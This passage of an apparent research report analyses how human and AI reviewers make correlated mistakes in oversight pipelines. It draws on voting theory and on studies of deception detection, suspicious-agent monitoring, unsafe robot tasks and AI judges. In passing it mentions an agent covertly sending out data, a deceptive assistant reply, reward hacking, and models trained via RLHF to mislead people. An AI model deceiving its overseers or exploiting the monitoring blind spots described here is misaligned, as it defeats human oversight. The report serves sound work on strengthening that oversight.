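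### When similarity is a sign of accuracy

Accurate experts tend to agree, and Broomell and Budescu derive the minimum correlation between their estimates. If each expert's estimates correlate with the truth at v, the experts' estimates must correlate with each other at 2v² − 1 or higher. For v = 0.9 the minimum is 0.62, so two experts whose estimates correlate at only 0.3 cannot both be that accurate. If their errors were independent, the correlation would be v², or 0.81. In the cases Broomell and Budescu plotted, the experts' estimates correlated at least as strongly as they would with independent errors, and usually more strongly, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their similarity.

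How often reviewers agree can help identify the good ones even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two reviewers are right on 90% of items and a third on 60%, each is equally accurate on good and bad items, and all errors are independent. The two accurate reviewers agree with each other on 82% of items, and each agrees with the weak one on 58%. An organisation that saw only these rates could correctly pick out the weak reviewer. But it would see much the same pattern if the first two were copies of one mediocre model and the third was an independent expert.

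### Majority votes

Pipelines that add several AIs to the human often count votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority voting between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

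*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects this last conclusion as untenable. Even secret votes are not independent, because a misleading witness, shared concepts and methods, or a hot room can affect all the voters at once. Dietrich and List (2004) model the shared evidence explicitly. Jurors who interpret the same evidence separately are independent given that evidence but not given the truth, because the evidence may be misleading.

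Suppose one item in ten comes with misleading evidence. Each reviewer is right on 35% of those items and 85% of the rest, or 80% overall. The table compares their majority vote with that of reviewers who are also right 80% of the time but whose errors are fully independent.

| Reviewers voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one item in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
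| 3 | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 90.0% |

With three votes the difference is small, and a team that tested only small panels might well miss it. Beyond about 11 votes, adding reviewers lowers the panel's accuracy because they all share the same evidence. The extra reviewers correct almost no further errors on ordinary items, but they make a wrong majority more likely on misleading ones.

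Conditioning on more facts doesn't make Condorcet's theorem apply. Describing each item in enough detail, including whether its evidence misleads, could make the reviewers' errors independent given the description. But the theorem also requires them to be right more than half the time under every description, and on the misleading items they are not. *Jury Theorems* calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It favors a theorem that requires only that voters' chance of being right exceed 50% by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. Larger groups are then still more accurate, though not infallible. The reviewers in the table fail even this weaker condition, because they are right 35% of the time on some items and there are no items on which they are right 65% of the time to offset these.

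### Why hard items make independent reviewers fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts tend to wear out independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

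Their model imagines a whole population of programmers who could have written the software. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it. Draw two programs at random and independently, and both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

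P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs' failures are always somewhat dependent. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives phi.

The same model applies with reviewers in place of programs and bad plans in place of inputs. If half the bad plans fool 35% of reviewers and the other half fool 5%, each reviewer approves 20% of bad plans on average. Two reviewers who never communicate both approve 6.25% of them, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and phi is 0.14. The earlier example, in which a quarter of the bad plans fooled 80% of reviewers and the rest fooled nobody, is a more extreme case with a phi of 0.75.

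The voting table also fits this model, with a θ of 15% on ordinary items and 65% on misleading ones. A majority vote reduces failures where θ is below one half and increases them where it is above. Eckhardt and Lee therefore doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem. Two sets of items can have the same average error rate and the same phi, yet a large panel can reduce failures on one set and increase them on the other.

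Their result depends on drawing both programs from one population. A human and an AI come from different populations, so a plan has one level of difficulty for people and another for AIs. The extra shared error is then the covariance between the two levels instead of a variance, so uneven difficulty adds shared error only to the extent that people and AIs find the same plans hard. The covariance can also be negative. Suppose each bad plan in one half of the set fools 35% of people and 5% of AIs, and each in the other half fools 5% of people and 35% of AIs. Each reviewer still approves 20% of bad plans on average, but both approve the same bad plan only 1.75% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

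### How accurate the AI has to be

Some images are hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted pictures into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. They then fitted a statistical model that combined the answers and confidence of two humans, two machines, or one of each. The correlation between the scores underlying the answers was around 0.4 for a human and a machine, 0.7 for two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

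The lower correlation gives the mixed pair an advantage, but only if its members are similarly accurate. Let h and m be the strength of the human and the machine, meaning how far the correct label's score stands out from the others relative to the noise. If ρ is the correlation between them, the squared strength of the mixed pair is

(h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good humans this reduces to h² × 2/(1 + ρ), which is Clemen and Winkler's effective number again. A mixed pair is worth having, in the paper's sense, if it beats both two humans and two machines. With the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their own predictions, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between machines, the condition gives these limits:

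| Correlation between human and machine | Machine strength, relative to the human, at which the mixed pair is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 to 2.43 |
| 0.33 (close to the measured value) | 0.79 to 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

So even a fully independent machine can be too weak to be a better partner than a second human, or so strong that a second machine would be a better partner than the human. At a correlation of 0.5, the human and the machine have to be nearly equal in accuracy for the mixed pair to beat both alternatives. The table leaves out extreme mismatches, in which a very weak classifier is useful only for cancelling the other's errors, as in the downtime example. Within the limits, a machine that is somewhat worse than a person can still add more than a second person would. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes fell outside these limits.

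The experiment also measured how much accuracy is lost when judgments are reduced to labels. On the least distorted images, human–machine pairs were right 89.5% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 93.3% when it also used their confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to mix up. On the most distorted images, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 74.8%, and the machine's confidence contributed most of the improvement. A pipeline that records only "approve" or "reject" does not keep the reviewers' confidence.

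### When a person counts the same evidence twice

In that experiment, a statistical model combined the two sources and accounted for how strongly they correlated. In most review work, a person combines them. Amin and colleagues, whose disease example appeared earlier, also model a person who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence when it isn't. Economists call this correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in people.

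In Amin and colleagues' model, the true value of a quantity produces many small clues. The human and the AI each see some of these clues and average them. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already had, so all of the AI's clues are new to the human when λ = 0 and none are when λ = 1.

Three precisions complete the model, where precision means one divided by the variance. They are τ0 for what anyone would know beforehand, τH for the human's clues and τA for the AI's. The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate. A human working alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone has 1/(τ0 + τA). A human who uses the AI's answer and ignores the overlap has a loss of

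1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss the human would have if all the AI's clues were new. The second is the extra loss from wrongly assuming they are. The AI brings less information than the human thinks, and the clues both of them saw get too much weight.

In this example, τ0 and τH are 1 and λ is 0.7, so the human already has 70% of the AI's information. With a weak AI, whose precision is 0.4, T is 2.4 and the loss is 0.417 + 0.097, or 0.514. The human's loss without the AI is 0.500, so the AI makes the human's estimates worse. A human who allowed for the overlap would have a loss of 0.489, so the AI's answer does contain some useful information. The table adds two stronger AIs with the same overlap.

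| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, ignoring overlap | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The middle AI improves the human's estimates despite the double counting. The strongest AI would do better alone, unless the human learned to allow for the overlap.

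Amin and colleagues prove that the pattern depends on two values of λ. Below λ = 1/2, an AI of any strength helps, because more than half of its information is new and that outweighs the double counting. Above 1/2, an AI makes the human worse unless its precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in the example. The other threshold is

λ = 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

or 0.75 with these figures. If the overlap is greater than that, a human who ignores it never does better with the AI than the better of the two would do alone. The human should work alone while the AI is the weaker of the two, and the AI should work alone once it is the stronger. The threshold is higher when the human's clues are strong compared with what everyone knew beforehand.

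An ordinary error correlation can hide this problem. The correlation between the weak AI's errors and the human's is only 0.44, even though 70% of the AI's information is redundant. The AI has few clues, so most of its error is noise the human doesn't share, which keeps the correlation low.

According to the model, a better AI of the same kind won't have less overlap with the human. If each new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, such as text on the web, λ stays roughly constant while τA rises. λ changes when the AI gets access to a new kind of data or the human starts looking at different things. The model therefore predicts that as AIs improve, leaving the human out eventually gives the smaller error, assuming people never learn to allow for the overlap. In the model, a human who does allow for it always adds something.

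The model assumes the human knows exactly how accurate the AI is, which favors the human. Its thresholds are for estimates, so they can't be applied directly to approvals and rejections. Amin and colleagues suggest training AIs to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that help users avoid double counting. They leave measuring λ in real work, such as medical diagnosis, to future research.

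## How often humans and AI systems make the same mistakes

Researchers measure how much a person's errors overlap with an AI's by giving both the same items, keeping their answers separate, and scoring them against an answer key. Much of the older work used narrow prediction tasks and weak models. Shi and colleagues, whose household-robot tasks appeared earlier in this report, assembled what they describe as the largest known set of tasks that resemble AI oversight.

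### People and models on eight safety tasks

The set has 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without AI help and three under each of two kinds of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human committee's verdict. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered each item five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its verdict.

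Without help, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%.

| Share of all 3,957 items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Human committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If their errors were independent, the committees and Sonnet would both have been wrong on 13.0% of items (0.375 × 0.347). They were both wrong on 22.0%, nine points more. The committees were wrong on 24% of the items Sonnet got right and 63% of those it got wrong.

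Shi and colleagues found a phi of 0.41 between the committees and the models, and 0.60 between the two models, on 3,163 held-out test items. The committees were slightly less accurate than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

The overlap in mistakes varied widely between tasks. For each dataset, Shi and colleagues report the score of a perfect selector, which takes the right answer whenever either the unassisted committee or Sonnet has it. The selector's errors are therefore the cases that both got wrong. Combining its score with each side's accuracy gives the following figures.

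| Task | Items | Human wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this task? (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 15.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.57 |
| Cultural facts (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 29.0% | 27.2% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
| Is this message deceptive? (Liars' Bench) | 371 | 53.1% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 60.1% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 0.37 |
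| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 240 | 19.6% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? (Attune) | 412 | 53.9% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |
| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 39% | 31.1% | 15.1% | 12% | 0.13 |
| Bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 58 | 62.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 9.6% | −0.06 |

The last two datasets are too small to tell whether their correlations differ from zero. The average correlation across the eight datasets is 0.29 if they are weighted equally and 0.38 if they are weighted by number of items. Both averages are below the pooled correlation of 0.41, because pooling easy datasets with hard ones adds some correlation.

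The robot tasks are the closest to approving an agent's plan, and they have the highest correlation between human and AI errors. The committee alone was wrong on 15.3% of them. When Sonnet agreed with the committee, the shared verdict was still wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% if their errors had been independent. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings on these tasks, so the high correlation may partly reflect those particular people. On SHADE-Arena, Sonnet's agreement was much stronger evidence and lowered the chance of a wrong verdict from 39% to 25%, close to the 22% expected with independent errors.

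Phi alone doesn't show how many unsafe human approvals a model would catch. On robot tasks that spell out the objects and actions, people wrongly accepted about one unsafe task in ten. Sonnet correctly refused only two of the tasks they wrongly accepted, and it accepted 48 unsafe tasks that people correctly refused. A company that used Sonnet to check human approvals would have caught almost none of the dangerous ones. Gemini was the better safeguard because it refused eight of the unsafe tasks that people accepted. Its overall phi with the committees on these tasks was still close to Sonnet's, at about 0.53 compared with 0.57.

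On the insider trading part of Liars' Bench, Sonnet's errors were mostly false alarms. It wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. Using Sonnet to check the messages people approved would have been useful here, but it would also have led to many needless reviews.

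When the two sides disagree, someone has to work out which is right. A rule that always picked the correct side would have scored 78.0% with the committees and Sonnet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and reviewers, and the best selection rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better side alone. The models' confidence was a poor guide on some of the most important items. For example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people correctly refused.

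### When people saw the AI's suggestions

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but no indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Condition | Human accuracy, all items | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | Phi with that model |
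|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

AI help hardly changed overall accuracy, but the raters who had it corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The phi values, calculated from the published accuracies, rose above the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. With AI help, the human committee was about as redundant a check on Sonnet as Gemini was.

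These comparisons between conditions do not prove causal effects, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study between July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. They also scored raters against answers the models gave on their own, which could differ from the suggestions the raters saw. For the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

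Still, individual items show how the change could come about. In one conversation from Liars' Bench, a user asks which statement about eating disorders fits "my demographic trend". The assistant picks an answer that presumes the user is male, then says it has no information about the user's gender. The answer key labels this deceptive, and all three unassisted raters did too. Sonnet's top answer was that the assistant was honest, but it listed the opposite reading as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw both readings chose honest. More generally, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune.

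People also approved more unsafe tasks when they had the help. Among unsafe robot tasks that came with detailed instructions, they wrongly accepted 10.3% without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's candidates and 15.1% with Gemini's smaller questions.

### Other comparisons of people and models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, found fewer human corrections. The researchers gathered 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and deception detection. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The researchers left one dataset out of the main comparison because the model got 98.3% of it right. On the remaining test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

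People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Given those accuracies, both failed on about 22%, compared with 16% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors (phi) is then about 0.29, lower than in the later study. But people corrected only 29% of the model's errors, compared with 37% of Sonnet's in the later study, because they were wrong so often themselves.

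Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tested AI help on 191 items where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised human accuracy on the test portion from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a test of everyday reasoning, people often made mistakes on the same problems as AI models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people the start and end of short stories and asked which of two explanations better connected them. Each person saw 40 of the 160 stories. People were right 82.5% of the time on stories that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%. On stories that at least six of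 the eight models tested got wrong, people were right 48.7% of the time.

These figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on only about 17 stories, so the 47.8% comes from a small sample. Arthur reports a correlation of 0.53 between whether the model was right on a story and the share of people who were right. Phi between a single person and the model is lower, only about 0.26 in the same data, because the 0.53 is based on averages of about 30 people per story. Averaging removes most of their individual slips and leaves the difficulty they share.

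Vision research adds a comparison between people and other people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed experiments in which people and 31 models identified objects in distorted photographs. They used a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Error consistency equals phi when the two reviewers have the same error rate and is closer to zero otherwise. In the earlier example, where the human approves 20 of 100 bad plans and the AI approves 5 of those 20 and no others, phi is 0.46 and error consistency is 0.35.

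For almost all the models, error consistency on photographs was higher between two people than between a person and the model. Steyvers and colleagues found the same ordering in the image experiment described in the previous section. On these tasks, a person's errors were more independent of an AI's than of another person's.

People tended to fail on the same photographs when the distortion was moderate. With heavier distortion their errors overlapped less, and where they did no better than guessing, the overlap almost disappeared. People therefore seem more likely to make the same mistake when an image looks like something else than when it is unrecognizable.

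### Two wrong answers need not match

When an item has more than two possible answers, two reviewers can both be wrong but give different answers. Their disagreement would alert someone to the problem, but phi and error consistency both count this as a shared error. Each cultural question required four true-or-false answers, so the 16.3% that the committees and Sonnet both got wrong may include some on which they visibly disagreed.

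Xu, Dickens and colleagues dealt with this by also measuring how often both sides named the same wrong object when they both misread a photograph. People often made the same mistake as other people, particularly when the distortion was moderate. Models matched people's mistakes less often, but did so with some kinds of distortion.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions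 both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The rate of false agreement is the share of questions that both models get wrong, multiplied by the share of those on which they give the same answer. If two models both get the same 20% of questions wrong and give the same answer on 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer for 12% of all questions.

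Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two parts in a single measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but "observed" is now the probability that two models would choose the same option:

observed = average over items of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

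The sum covers all the options for an item. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The second part of "expected" assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and both wrong on the same 14%, have an error consistency of 0.63 whatever wrong answers they give. If each model puts all its probability on the answer it gives, CAPA is 0.65 when they always give the same wrong answer on that 14% and 0.25 when they always give different ones. CAPA also treats a model that is 51% sure of an answer differently from one that is 99% sure, although both would give the same answer. When there are only two options and the models report no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

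### Whether a second AI would do as well as a person

In Shi and colleagues' data, errors matched more closely between two models than between a human and a model, as in the study of synthetic legal evidence described earlier. More accurate models also seem to resemble one another more. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for shared developers and, where they had the data, for model size and design.

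Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on benchmark questions, so they cannot show how similar the newest models are. They also don't show whether people and models are converging, but Goel and colleagues mention earlier vision research by Geirhos and others in which models trained on more data made errors more like people's.

Similarity between models affects reviews in which one AI judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% from a more capable Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

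Larger panels of AI judges help less than they would if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation (phi) between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of language questions and on a set about choosing the better chatbot reply. On the first set, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On the other three, the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote.

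Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but they chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them. On the other 22, their wrong answers differed, which would have warned anyone checking for disagreement.

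Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average phi of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost the same as the value Shi and colleagues found between later Claude and Gemini models on quite different tasks. Kohli's average of 0.39 is about the same as the human–model correlation in Shi and colleagues' study. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a second AI is always more redundant than a person, because that depends on the AI, the person and the task.

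### Careless raters and committees

The raters in these studies were mostly online participants, not professionals reviewing work in their own field. Some will have hurried or guessed, and random mistakes lower the measured correlation. In the earlier example, the human and the AI each approve 20 of 100 bad plans, and 14 of those are the same, which gives a phi of 0.63. If the human decides a fifth of the plans by coin toss, phi falls to about 0.46. The human then approves 26 of the bad plans, and the AI catches about half of those, up from 30%.

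The AI is more useful to this careless reviewer because it can catch random slips, but it is no better at catching the mistakes that both tend to make. A company that measured how often the AI and hurried raters made the same mistakes, and then used careful experts as reviewers, would therefore overestimate how many of the experts' mistakes the AI would catch.

Committees raise the measured correlation between human and AI errors, because taking the majority of three answers removes many individual slips and leaves the errors that people have in common. Shi and colleagues also report results for single raters, which show lower correlations with Sonnet on nearly every dataset. Phi is about 0.47 for a single rater and 0.57 for a committee on the robot tasks, and 0.32 and 0.42 on the cultural questions. The single-rater figure is usually more relevant because most review pipelines have one person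 looking at each item.

The lower figure doesn't mean a single person is a better check on the AI. On the cultural questions, committees corrected 40% of Sonnet's errors and single raters corrected 34%. On the robot tasks, single raters did slightly better, correcting 49% to the committees' 46%.

Committee size can also distort a comparison between conditions. Some of Shi and colleagues' early data had no condition label, and their software counted it as unassisted. As a result, each factual question had about seven unassisted answers and about three assisted ones. The larger committees were more accurate, so the apparent effect of the AI's help was reversed until the researchers removed the early data. Their software also discarded answers to the cultural questions that were not in the expected format. This removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from raters who had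 Gemini's smaller questions, because those raters used a form that restricted what they could type. This uneven removal accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset.

Raters' activity off the platform is harder to check. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but the other instructions the researchers inspected did not specify whether raters could search the web. Any rater who used a chatbot's answers would have copied its mistakes into the human data, making the overlap between human and AI mistakes look larger than it was.

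### Items chosen because models fail on them

Researchers can't study shared mistakes on items that nobody gets wrong, so they choose difficult ones. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one on hidden flaws in code, where the model scored 95.8%, and another on reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring rules, where it scored 96%. High scores were the most common reason for rejection. Arthur's stories came from a collection whose makers had used an older language model to select the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart.

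The finding that a person and an AI both failed on 22% of items is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. If an AI is wrong on 5% of a company's items and people correct 37% of its errors, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study, both will fail on about 3%. But people might correct a different share of errors in ordinary work. Choosing datasets on which a model does badly can favour tasks where people have an advantage. The few errors of an AI that is usually right may also be subtler than those in a benchmark, so that people catch fewer of them. None of these studies shows which effect is larger.

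### Mistakes in the answer key

In all these measurements, an answer counts as a mistake if it differs from the answer key. When the key is wrong, two reviewers who are both right therefore appear to have made the same mistake. For example, if two reviewers are each right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of the items and phi will be 0. If the key is wrong on a random 10% of the items, both will appear to be wrong on 10% of them, and phi will appear to be 0.17.

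Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 51 of the 511 robot tasks could have a wrong label. The committees and Sonnet failed together on 60 tasks. There is no sign that so many labels are wrong, but label errors could account for much of the highest correlation in the study. The researchers call one label debatable, under which the robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance. They also found that the agent in a SHADE-Arena transcript labelled not suspicious had sent out data it shouldn't have. The label seemed to record whether the agent's secret task had succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious.

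Attune's answer key is the preference of the person who took part in the original conversation, but the raters and models did not see the earlier messages. In one item, one of the two replies ends by asking about a film the user had watched. Both models rejected that reply, and Sonnet explained that the question seemed out of place, but the user preferred it. Sonnet's reasoning was sensible given what it could see, so if a rater made the same "error", it would be better explained by the missing context than by a shared weakness.

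Arthur's results are open to a similar doubt. People did no better than chance on the stories DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models reasoned rather than memorised the answers. But the answer key relies on one group of people writing an explanation and another altering it slightly to make it wrong. If both explanations were still plausible after the change, people and models would seem to fail on a story that has no clear answer.

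Answer keys can also hide shared errors, which is more dangerous for anyone deciding how far to trust agreement. If the people who wrote the key had the same blind spot as the reviewer and the AI, all three will give the same wrong answer, and the item will count as a success. In the example with 14 shared false approvals among 100 bad plans, the key would list only 93 bad plans if its authors also missed the flaw in 7 of those 14. The reviewer and the AI would both approve 7 of the 93. The false-agreement rate would then appear to be 7.5% instead of 14%, and phi would appear to be 0.46 instead of 0.63.

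In Kohli's study, the right answer to each item is whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, and models that avoid it are marked wrong. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16 between two people's errors, which seems hard to reconcile with the vision studies, where people's errors resembled each other more than they resembled the models'. The way Kohli's study defines the right answer probably explains part of the difference. In the vision experiments, the right answer was the object in the original photograph, so a mistake that everyone made still counted as a mistake.

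However, a faulty key can't account for all of the overlap between Kohli's models. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items. Random mistakes in the key would not produce such a lopsided pattern, so the models probably share a tendency to see contradictions where most people see none. These results could not reveal a tendency that the annotators shared with the models.

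## Why an AI's mistakes come to match its reviewer's

An AI can pick up human mistakes at four points. The text it learns from contains human errors, and the labels it learns from record human judgements. Developers may train it to win human approval. During the review, it may see the human's verdict before giving its own. Researchers have run experiments on all four points. Most of these experiments test how a finished model behaves, and only a few change the training to see what difference it makes.

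### Learning from human text

Changes of wording that shouldn't matter can lead people and language models to get the same problem wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models nearly all get this right. If the soup is on the table, both tend to answer, wrongly, that it gets warmer. The choice of food also matters. 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on the table gets colder, but fewer than 1% gave the same answer for stew.

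People tended to repeat their errors, which inattention doesn't explain. When the researchers asked a second group of 70 people some questions more than once, the odds of a wrong answer were nearly four times as high for someone who had got that question wrong before.

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some respond mainly to the objects in a scene, others to abstract relations such as "north of". Switching off the object-sensitive heads quickly made a model's answers less like people's, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. The human-like errors therefore seem to come from associations with particular things, such as stews and stoves. The models presumably learned these associations from text that people wrote, but nobody trained a model on different text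 for comparison. Some of the answers are also debatable, since a reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume the stew was going there.

In a review pipeline, the equivalent would be an unsafe plan that differs from hundreds of safe ones only in the name of one database. A person and an AI could both approve it if they both judge plans by how much they resemble safe ones.

Similar errors occur in formal logic. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second possibility could be true and Sally could still hold a king, but 60% of people in an earlier experiment thought it did. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological theory of such mistakes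 to generate 383 problems and tested 38 models on them. Many models, like people, made fewer of the predicted mistakes when the premises came in the opposite order. But the study did not test people on these problems, so a "human-like" error here means one that the theory predicts. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared models' answers with people's and found similar categories of error in both, but weaker and less consistent effects of order in the models.

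Models can also learn factual misconceptions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models repeat race-based misconceptions about medicine. A clinician who learned the same misconception would see nothing wrong with an answer that repeated it.

### Learning from human labels

Developers often train an AI to predict people's verdicts and then use it as a judge. If it predicted one reviewer's verdicts perfectly, it would approve every bad plan that the reviewer approves. It would get a perfect score when tested against that reviewer's verdicts but be worthless as a second opinion.

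Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came fairly close to building such a judge by hand. They noticed in a pilot that people check a program mostly by running two or three simple tests, so they made an automatic reviewer that approves any program that passes the two easiest tests for its task. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). People's verdicts correlated less strongly with whether the programs were correct (0.49).

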